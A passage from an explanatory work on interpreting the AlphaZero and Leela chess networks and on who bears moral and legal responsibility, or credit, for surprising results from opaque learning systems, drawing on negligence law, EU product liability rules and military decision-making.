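The team also did the reverse, predicting the network's estimate v from human concepts. When the prediction used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the piece values settled after about 128,000 training steps, close to those taught in chess books. With broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

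Vladimir Kramnik, a member of the team, examined the same period of training from a chess player's perspective. He received random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions and looked for differences in how they played.

| Versions compared | What Kramnik noticed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | The earlier version judged material crudely and lost it in exchanges |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | The later version understood king safety better, and the earlier one underestimated its attacks and sacrifices |
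| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | The later version knew better which attacks would fail, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won |

Kramnik gave this reading before he saw the team's measurements, and it largely agrees with them. People could therefore describe AlphaZero's development in ordinary chess language without looking inside the network.

His further suggestion, that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play, has weaker support. The team played the versions against each other from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences are small, and although AlphaZero improved faster in sharp positions at both stages, this does not show that it learned tactics first.

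AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players. Its network began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, then narrowed them until its uncertainty equaled that of a choice between seven or eight equally likely moves. By the same measure, recorded human play widened from the equivalent of 1.3 first moves before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century.

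### The same training with different random numbers

The comparisons of design choices did not show whether AlphaZero would choose the same openings if its designers trained it again. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random numbers, looking at the Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which Black's main replies are a knight move called the Berlin Defence and a pawn move to a6.

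| Training run | Probability of the Berlin Defence | Probability of the pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

The designers made the same choices for each training run, so chance decided which defence AlphaZero preferred. Its strong preference for the Berlin in the experiments with chess variants might therefore have been different in another run. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two defences, which fits the idea that details of training matter most when several moves are almost equally good.

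The concepts were much more stable, emerging in much the same layers and at much the same times when the team repeated its probing on a second run. The concepts found in one AlphaZero are therefore a fairly good guide to those in another, though the two may favour different openings.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only the concepts that people think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not.

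They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it had rejected. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the chosen line because it contained more of some concept, and that a list of weights v could represent this concept. They therefore looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which

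v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for a layer's activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected line. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something. Unlike the probes, this method uses the search as well as the network.

The search produced many candidate concepts, most of them probably familiar or relevant to only one position. To find the useful ones, the team took an early version of AlphaZero for each one, choosing a version that rarely picked the same moves as the final version in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts that improved its choices more than training on random positions did, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

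The team then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. It kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would pass both tests. A concept that passes the second test is less typical of human games, but someone may still have thought of it before.

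Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the concepts. They first chose moves without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Gain |
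|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large only a few per cent of the time. But much of the gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be luck.

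The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because after studying they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 and retreated it to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn move to h6. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour matters because, in one line that AlphaZero examined, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White stands better after that exchange. White would be lost if Black had not moved the pawn.

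The grandmaster called the bishop move clever and improved from zero out of four puzzles on this concept to two out of four. Another concept, giving up material for space, was harder to teach. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but rejected its move in a puzzle afterwards.

The study shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. It is weak evidence about how much of the rest they could learn, because the team discarded concepts that another network could not learn easily.

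### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found stronger evidence that a chess network can look ahead without a search. They studied a version of Leela's network, trained on self-play, that handles the 64 squares of the board separately and passes information between them through connections called attention. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe and repeat these experiments in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

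The experiments used puzzles in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. To solve such a puzzle by looking ahead, the network has to take this third move into account when it chooses the first.

Jenner and colleagues made small changes to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly changed the network's output. They ran the network on the altered board and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original board. If the network was using the information on that square, the correct first move should become less likely. Some of the largest effects came from the square where the third move would land, although no piece had moved there yet.

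They also blocked the attention connection that carried information from that square back to the square where the first move would land. This had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct move. Finally, they trained probes to identify the third move from the network's activity. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment, the probes succeeded in 90 per cent of the puzzles the network had solved.

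The probes show that information about the third move is present in the network, and the interventions show that the network uses it. Together they are much stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probes alone. However, the puzzles favoured look-ahead, because the researchers chose ones that were difficult for a weaker network and that this one solved.

### Correct moves that the network overrides

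Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens when the same network gets a puzzle wrong. They found the move it would choose after each of its 15 layers by switching off what the later layers add and passing the result to the output. In many puzzles, the move found at a middle layer was the winning one, but the full network chose another. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them.

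In these puzzles, 87.3 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still seemed to work, because probes could identify the third move in up to 79 per cent of the puzzles. In one example, blocking a single attention connection reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The network had apparently calculated something useful but given it too little weight.

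To find out why, the researchers measured how the moves preferred by each layer would change features such as king safety. Later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. They then adjusted activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but perhaps not that it is the whole explanation. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change produced 519 new correct answers and 129 new mistakes. The published percentages imply that no layer had previously solved about 240 of the 519 puzzles, so the change did more than recover answers that earlier layers had found. It also made the network favor riskier moves in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

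The preference for safety may also be sensible in ordinary games. The network's tournament rating fell from 2,268 to 1,670 without its last layer, so removing that layer would be a very bad way to correct the preference.

The mistake also does not seem to come from the objective that Leela's developers chose, which is to train the network to imitate the search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. They suggest that the network learned a preference that suits most training positions and applies it too widely. KataGo's network may have made a similar mistake when it failed to recognise a forbidden recapture in the gift attack.

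With enough search, Leela still solves the forgotten puzzles, so someone who plays against the complete program would see this fault much less often than someone who studies the network alone.

### Breaking a network into readable parts

The experiments on look-ahead examine one calculation at a time. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break all of another Leela network into parts that people could understand.

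A network's individual activations are hard to interpret because each can take part in many unrelated calculations. The team therefore trained replacements for the attention layers and for the layers that process each square separately. The replacements approximate the originals but use only a few "features" at a time, each of which ideally has one meaning. For example, one feature marks the opponent's knights.

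Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Features from the attention layers averaged 3.73 and those from the other layers 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's original units. This is a clear improvement, although the panel was small.

The team also wrote rules for 21 features and checked them against real positions. The feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly, but features for tactics matched theirs much less closely. When the feature for the opponent's checkmate threats was active, the rule was right 67 per cent of the time, but the feature was active in only 10 per cent of the cases that the rule covered. Its meaning is probably narrower than the description. Some other features had no clear meaning.

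The team's main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once with a queen move. Without a search, the network slightly preferred a pawn capture. The researchers traced the problem to White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate.

| Change | Checkmating move | Pawn capture | Another queen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Remove the pawn from the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
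| Keep the pawn, but switch off the feature that marks it | 90.6% | 1.2% | 0.28% |

The last two rows are so similar that the feature almost certainly does what its description suggests. The team's account of why the pawn matters is less certain. They think the pawn makes the queen and king seem well protected, which makes the network less likely to act. But changing the feature for queen exchanges, one step in that account, raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 of the 62 percentage points to be explained.

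The finding still fits the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in a different Leela network by a different method. Neither study examined AlphaZero's network, which has a different design, so AlphaZero may not make the same mistakes.

### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions

A concept that people find in ordinary games might not work the same way elsewhere. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Their network had learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of teaching itself, so the study is only a comparison for AlphaZero.

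The team trained probes to recognise six concepts, such as control of the centre, in ordinary positions and then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960. Accuracy with the best method fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knights on strong, protected squares. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20 per cent, but its full results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and method.

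Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on understanding. They may be right, since it also plays much worse in Chess960. But a probe fitted to ordinary positions could fail even if the network still represented the concept in a slightly different form. Their probes also did worse in later layers, which they take as a sign that the network's thinking becomes less human. AlphaZero shows a similar decline for threats and material, for which McGrath and colleagues offer the less dramatic explanation that the network no longer needs the information.

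### Decoding, explaining and predicting

A probe that finds a concept does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a network tracks how many pawns have left the board. Rooks usually have more freedom when there are fewer pawns, so a probe for rook mobility might do well even if the network never calculates it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot rule this out.

The best way to check whether the network uses a concept is to change the network's internal activity for that concept and see whether its moves change. Schut and colleagues did this for familiar concepts in AlphaZero. When they strengthened a well-fitted concept, the network solved more puzzles on the same theme. But the forgotten puzzles show that even a calculation the network uses may not decide its move.

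An explanation of one move may also be little help in understanding the next. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that mattered most for the network's first choice of move in a position with the 100 that mattered most for its second choice. Typically, only about 13 were the same. Someone who knew about the pawn on g2 would still have to run the network to find out whether a pawn elsewhere would cause a similar mistake.

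The layer where a network does a particular calculation can also change. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied an eight-layer Maia network that imitates people and takes the player's rating as an input. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2,500, the calculation behind certain knight moves shifted 0.88 layers deeper, although the network's weights stayed the same. AlphaZero has no rating input, but the result is a reason not to assume that a calculation found in one layer will always happen there.

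Of the three kinds of opacity, people have made the most progress on AlphaZero's general strategy. They can say roughly how it values the pieces, when it learned to value king safety, and which defences depend on chance. This is still much less than the full list of features and weights that Stockfish's programmers could print in 2016. The r² of 0.75 means that AlphaZero's activity contains most of the information in Stockfish's score. It doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero people understand.

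For a single move, researchers can sometimes identify which piece or square made a difference and confirm it by experiment, which is more than Matthias expected. But each position takes careful work, and some of the intermediate steps in the explanation are still guesses.

People cannot reliably predict AlphaZero's moves. Grandmasters' puzzle scores are the nearest thing to a measurement. Even after studying a concept, these players, who were among the best in the world, matched AlphaZero's choice in only 46 per cent of difficult puzzles, up from 25 per cent before. The test covered only a few selected concepts.

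People can now better predict some kinds of mistake. Anyone who runs Leela's network without a search can expect it to miss sacrifices that it has partly computed, and can reduce this risk by allowing more search visits per move.

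## Responsibility for results that nobody could predict

People cannot reliably predict AlphaZero's next move, but they can predict that it will usually win and sometimes lose, and they increasingly know what kinds of mistake to look for. Whether this is enough to make anyone responsible for a particular result is a question of fairness that experiments on the network cannot settle.

### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a risk

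Suppose that someone makes a decision, such as keeping a dog or releasing a program, and it leads to harm. Two principles differ on what that person must have been able to foresee:

- Particular foresight: people are responsible for a harmful event only if they could reasonably have foreseen that event, at least in its main details.
- General foresight: people are responsible for a harmful event only if they could reasonably have foreseen that their decision might lead to an event of that kind, and roughly how likely and how serious it would be.

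Matthias's argument works only if responsibility requires something close to particular foresight, since the makers of a learning machine know much about its general behaviour. The tracing condition requires only general foresight. Both principles set only a minimum for responsibility, so someone who could foresee the harm may still have an excuse, such as having taken every sensible precaution.

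| | What happens | What the person could foresee | Particular foresight | General foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog owner | A dog that has snapped at strangers bites a visitor as she ties her shoe | The dog might bite someone | Excuses the owner | Does not excuse the owner |
| Employer | A courier firm never checks a new driver's record, and he reverses into a shop window | He might have an accident | Excuses the firm | Does not excuse the firm |
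| Drug maker | One patient in 10,000 develops a liver disease that no trial revealed | The drug might have rare side effects | Excuses the maker | Depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm |
| Chess coach | A pupil who has learned to attack gives up a rook for nothing, and her team loses | She might sometimes sacrifice too much | Excuses the coach | Does not excuse the coach, but the pupil chose the move |

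If responsibility required particular foresight, the owner of a dangerous dog would wrongly escape responsibility for every bite, because no owner can foresee which visitor a dog will bite or when. A defender of the principle could hold the owner responsible only for keeping the dog carelessly, and not for the bite, much as Matthias allows that a company might be at fault for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning. But then the owner would owe the injured visitor no more than he owes the visitors whom the dog ignored.

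If people are responsible for any result whose general kind they could foresee, their responsibility depends on how that kind is described. If a dog learned to turn on a tap and flooded the flat below, its owner could say that he had foreseen bites but not floods. If the kind were simply "harm", nobody would have an excuse, because almost any decision might lead to some harm.

A drug trial with 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. If a million people take the drug, about 100 will fall ill. The drug maker can work out these figures before it sells the drug, even though it does not know which organ the drug might damage.

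One reasonable way to choose the description is to ask whether someone who foresaw that kind of harm would have known which precautions to take. "Rare side effects that our trial was too small to detect" passes this test, unlike "harm of some sort", because the company could release the drug gradually, collect reports from doctors and withdraw the drug if a pattern appeared. The company would then be responsible for the illnesses that these precautions would have prevented, but probably not for the first few cases.

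Taking precautions can also remove blame when the harm was foreseeable. A firm with a hundred drivers can be sure that some will have accidents, but if it checks their records, trains them and maintains its vans, few people would blame it for each one.

The chess coach is the closest of the four to AlphaZero's designers, since she supplies a method and not the moves. Her responsibility is limited mainly because her pupils can answer for their own choices. AlphaZero cannot answer for its choices, so its designers cannot limit their responsibility on the same grounds.

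### Foreseeability in negligence

Courts have long faced the same choice between principles. In England and other common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so negligence law uses general foresight.

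*Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963, is the standard example. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside, it fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The Post Office had to pay even though nobody could have expected the explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

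A year later, the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* the other way. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. People could foresee a splash, but the cover underwent a chemical change that nobody knew about. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The court held that this was not the kind of accident the employer should have foreseen.

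The two decisions are hard to reconcile because both victims were burned by something obviously hot. They show that courts have no formula for how broadly to describe a kind of harm. If a vehicle driven by a self-taught program caused an accident, the claimant's lawyer would describe it broadly ("the vehicle hit someone") and the company's lawyer narrowly ("the vehicle misread a reflection in a puddle").

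Foreseeable harm is not enough for negligence, since the defendant must also have been careless. In a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. In an invented example, a company uses a self-taught program to steer warehouse vehicles. For £50,000 it could hire a team to search for situations in which the program fails. If the search would reduce the chance of a £10 million accident by one percentage point, it is worth £100,000, and the company would be careless to skip it. P is the probability of a kind of accident, so nobody has to predict a particular one. It may still be very hard to estimate for a new kind of system.

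### Liability without fault

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm even when they took every reasonable precaution. An employer must usually compensate the victims of an employee's negligence at work, however carefully it chose the employee. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knew his dog was dangerous had to pay for its bites even if he had chained it up properly.

The best-known extension of this idea followed the thalidomide scandal. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), the scandal and reforms across Europe led to Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The article quotes two reasons for the rule. Manufacturers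 can absorb losses better than individual consumers, through insurance or slightly higher prices, and injured people often struggle to prove what went wrong inside a factory.

Neither reason implies that the manufacturer deserves blame. A rule of this kind can therefore close the gap in compensation that lawyers worry about without answering Matthias's question about fairness. Calderonio thinks legal solutions in general often settle a case by convention and avoid the moral issue. However, compensation matters most to many victims.

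### The European Union's rules for products that learn

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out in some detail how liability without fault applies to learning systems. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from the 9 December given in the published text.

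Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not show that anyone was careless.

The rules would rarely apply to game programs. They cover death, injury and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a chess club could not claim for lost prize money. They also exclude free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

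The provisions on learning matter more for the general question. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble, which guides how courts read the binding articles, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This almost directly rejects Matthias's argument as a rule for compensation, because it treats a product's ability to behave unexpectedly as a reason to hold the manufacturer liable.

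Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software still under their control, including machine-learning software, and they keep control as long as they can supply updates. If Matthias's elevator injured the executive instead of making him late, its manufacturer could not escape liability on the grounds that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. If learning changes a product substantially, the law can treat it as a new product from that moment, with a new ten-year period for claims.

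The directive also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to disprove the presumption. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe, so a manufacturer could not protect itself by listing every strange thing its product might do.

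One defence, which lawyers call the development risk defence, still depends on knowledge. Manufacturers are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology while the product was under their control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot use its own engineers' ignorance as a defence. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

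The weakness that researchers found in KataGo shows how the defence might work. If a commercial delivery robot had a similar fault and injured someone before anybody knew about it, the manufacturer would have to show that nobody could have found the fault, not just that nobody had. Researchers found KataGo's weakness with a modified version of AlphaZero's own method, so a manufacturer who had never tried anything similar would probably lose. No court has yet decided such a case.

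The defence depends on whether the manufacturer could have discovered the defect, not on whether it could have predicted the particular output. A manufacturer who could have discovered that a robot misjudges reflections cannot rely on the defence just because nobody could predict which puddle it would misjudge. So even the part of the directive most favourable to manufacturers uses a form of general foresight.

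*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) recounts that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in late 2025. Claims based on carelessness therefore remain largely a matter for national law. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* reports that the Law Commission would include AI systems but keep the development risk defence. In cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, manufacturers would choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent, and trying to disprove it.

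### A commander who cannot judge the advice

A manufacturer can test a product before selling it, but a person who receives surprising advice may have to act on it within minutes. Simpson uses move 37 to examine this problem in military headquarters, where an AI system might recommend courses of action to a commander. His argument has four steps:

1. The most valuable recommendations will often be the surprising ones, because they can unbalance an enemy who expects ordinary tactics.
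2. If a recommendation is surprising, it looks worse than the alternatives by the standards that commanders have learned. The commander therefore cannot assess it on its merits and can only ask how reliable the system is in general.
3. Establishing the system's general reliability is mainly the job of the people who develop, test and approve it.
4. So if she uses the system as instructed and the plan fails, responsibility rests chiefly with those people. If they had good reason to approve it despite the risk, nobody is to blame.

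In one of his examples, the system recommends sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send soldiers on foot, because infantry can ambush tanks in narrow streets. The system may have calculated that the town has almost no enemy infantry and that the tank can reach a crucial bridge in time. The commander might not see these calculations, only a plan that breaks a basic rule and puts the tank's crew in unusual danger.

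Simpson adds that she may never find out whether the advice was good. If she follows it and loses the tank, nobody can replay the battle with her own plan. Exercises help, but real enemies adapt to whatever has worked against them.

Simpson thinks that having a person approve each decision does not solve the problem. He imagines a gun on a ship that has to destroy 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to authorise the shots, which gives her five milliseconds for each target. The armed forces could use her approval to shift legal liability onto her, but he considers this exploitation. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a related complaint about civilian systems. Powerful developers, it says, can pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, even though those organisations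 are often less able to prevent harm.

The second step is the weakest, because a commander can know something more specific than a system's overall reliability. Suppose an army tests 1,000 recommendations in simulations, where it can run both the system's plan and the staff's plan.

| | Recommendations | System's plan succeeds | Staff's plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% | 90% |
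| Surprising | 100 | 60% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 91.5% | 88% |

A commander who knew only the bottom row would follow the system every time. With the separate figures, she would follow its ordinary advice and reject its surprising advice, raising the success rate to 92.5 per cent. This does not refute Simpson, because the people who approve the system would have to collect the figures and give them to her. But the commander would still judge which kind of situation she is in.

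### Judgment about opaque systems

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the commander a much larger role. They agree that people may be unable to see how a system reaches its outputs, but argue that a skilled user can still come to know the system, much as a handler knows a working animal. The handler cannot read the animal's mind but notices when it is tired, confused or about to misbehave. Similarly, a commander who has trained with a system may learn to recognise when it is near its limits.

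Wood and Rebera also set a stricter default, under which a commander should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, and should first consider a predictable system or human subordinates. They treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can exhaust. In their view, the best reason to delegate a task is that she would otherwise have too little judgment left for more important decisions, and she has delegated too much if she ends the day with plenty to spare.

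Simpson, by contrast, holds that commanders have a duty to follow a system's advice if their armed forces know that doing so leads to better results. He considers an objection from medicine, where patients may reasonably reject advice that nobody can explain to them, even if it would improve their chances. He replies that patients risk their own health, while a commander risks other people's lives and has no right to accept worse results for the sake of an explanation.

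The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Simpson's duty applies only when the system is known to be superior, and Wood and Rebera allow commanders to use systems that improve results. Both also hold that responsibility does not disappear. Wood and Rebera write that it "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated".

They disagree about how much a user can learn from experience, and Wood and Rebera offer no experiments on this. The evidence from KataGo is discouraging, because an animal handler relies on signs of trouble and KataGo showed its users almost none before it lost a circular group.

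The same case also creates a difficulty for Simpson. The people who approve a system test it against the opponents they can think of, and a good record against those opponents is weak evidence of how it will do against one who is looking for a weakness. In a war, the commander in the field might be the first to notice that the enemy has found a weakness. Even if she cannot judge individual recommendations, she should report a suspicious pattern of failures and stop using the system if they continue. Simpson's argument excuses her for following approved advice, but not for ignoring such a pattern.

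### Results that people can check

People can sometimes check a result directly, without having to understand or trust the system that produced it. Two later DeepMind systems based on AlphaZero produced results that could be checked this way.

AlphaTensor, from 2022, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. DeepMind turned the problem into a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to a method, and the player tries to complete a correct method in as few moves as possible. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0.

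Anyone can check such a method with school algebra. For example, if the top row of the first matrix is a, b and the right-hand column of the second is f, h, the top right number of the product should be af + bh. Strassen's method obtains it by adding two of its seven products, a(f − h) and (a + b)h:

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh

Checking the other three numbers takes a few more lines. The check works equally well whether the method came from Strassen, AlphaTensor or a guess.

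AlphaDev, a 2023 system, builds short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time. Its program for sorting three numbers uses 17 instructions, one fewer than the best version people had written. Because the program only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends only on their order. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties, so 13 tests cover every possible input. DeepMind's team added AlphaDev's sorting programs to a widely used C++ library.

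An engineer who runs these checks has excellent control over whether a faulty method is used, even if she does not know how the network found it. She also easily meets the tracing condition, since she knows exactly what the method does. If she skipped the checks and the method failed, the opacity of AlphaTensor or AlphaDev would not excuse her.

A check covers only what people think to check. AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works only in a restricted arithmetic and gives wrong answers in ordinary arithmetic, so an engineer who checked it for the wrong kind of numbers would be responsible for the mistake. Checking the algebra also doesn't show that a method is the best possible. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced another of its results, for 5 × 5 matrices in the same restricted arithmetic, from 96 multiplications to 95.

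A move in Go usually can't be checked this way. To prove that move 37 wins, someone would need a good answer to every possible reply by Lee Sedol, then to every reply after that, until the end of the game. Simpson cites averages of about 250 possible moves per turn and 150 moves per game. At those averages, Lee would have had 57 moves left, which gives roughly 250⁵⁷, or 10¹³⁷, lines of play, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

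Some positions are simple enough to check completely, such as a checkmate in three moves or a fight in one corner of a Go board. For most others, people must rely on indirect evidence, such as the results of many games from the same position or another program's evaluation. This evidence can be good, but it can reflect the program's own blind spots, as when one copy of KataGo is used to confirm another's evaluation of a circular group. The commander's tank is even harder to assess because no rulebook lists the enemy's possible replies.

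### Who deserves the credit

Surprising results in games rarely harm anyone, so people more often ask whom to praise for them than whom to blame. Foreseeing the general kind of result is not enough to earn that praise. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows they might win, but nobody admires the winner's skill. DeepMind's team expected AlphaGo to find strong moves that people had overlooked. The team earned credit for the program through this expectation and the work that made it reasonable, but AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit was not the team's idea.

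In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this kind of shortfall an achievement gap, the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap. It arises when a machine helps produce something valuable but the people involved contribute too little for the result to count as their achievement. An achievement usually takes effort, and it must come from a person's own ability rather than luck.

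Lee Sedol won only the fourth game of the match, and his move 78 decided it. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of that move at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for its own move 37. Nobody doubts that move 78 was Lee's achievement, because he found it himself under great pressure. The two moves were about equally unexpected, so surprise cannot be the reason a person gets credit for a move.

People can therefore deserve more blame for bad results than credit for good ones. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argued in 2023 that people who use language models may deserve less credit for good results than they would for their own writing, while remaining fully open to blame for bad ones. By the same reasoning, the committee of the chess club that borrowed AlphaZero could be blameworthy for entering the program carelessly but would deserve very little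 praise for a brilliant win.

Simpson's commander seems to be in a different position. Simpson thinks she gives up praise as well as blame when she follows an approved system, and he expects this to end the long tradition of celebrating great generals. But choosing when to rely on a system can take skill, as Wood and Rebera maintain. A commander who chose well would deserve some praise for her judgment, even if she did not think of the plan.

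Unexplained harm leaves a victim with a complaint, but nobody is hurt when a good idea has no one to credit, so it is fair to ask whether an achievement gap matters. Danaher and Nyholm are more concerned about work, where achievement is part of what makes a job meaningful. If machines make the difficult decisions, people may have fewer chances to achieve anything, even if everyone agrees on how to share the credit.

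Professional Go players have lived with stronger programs since 2016, so their games offer some evidence on this. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, the professionals' decisions improved, and they more often played moves that nobody had played before in the same position. Players probably copied some of these moves from programs, which would make them a smaller achievement. But a player who faces a new move during a game still has to find the reply alone, and credit for that reply is no harder to assign than it was before AlphaGo.

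People can also earn credit by recognising, checking or extending what a program has found. AlphaTensor's designers saw that they could turn matrix multiplication into a game, which was an original mathematical idea as well as a piece of engineering. Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's method and deserve credit for removing one more multiplication from it.
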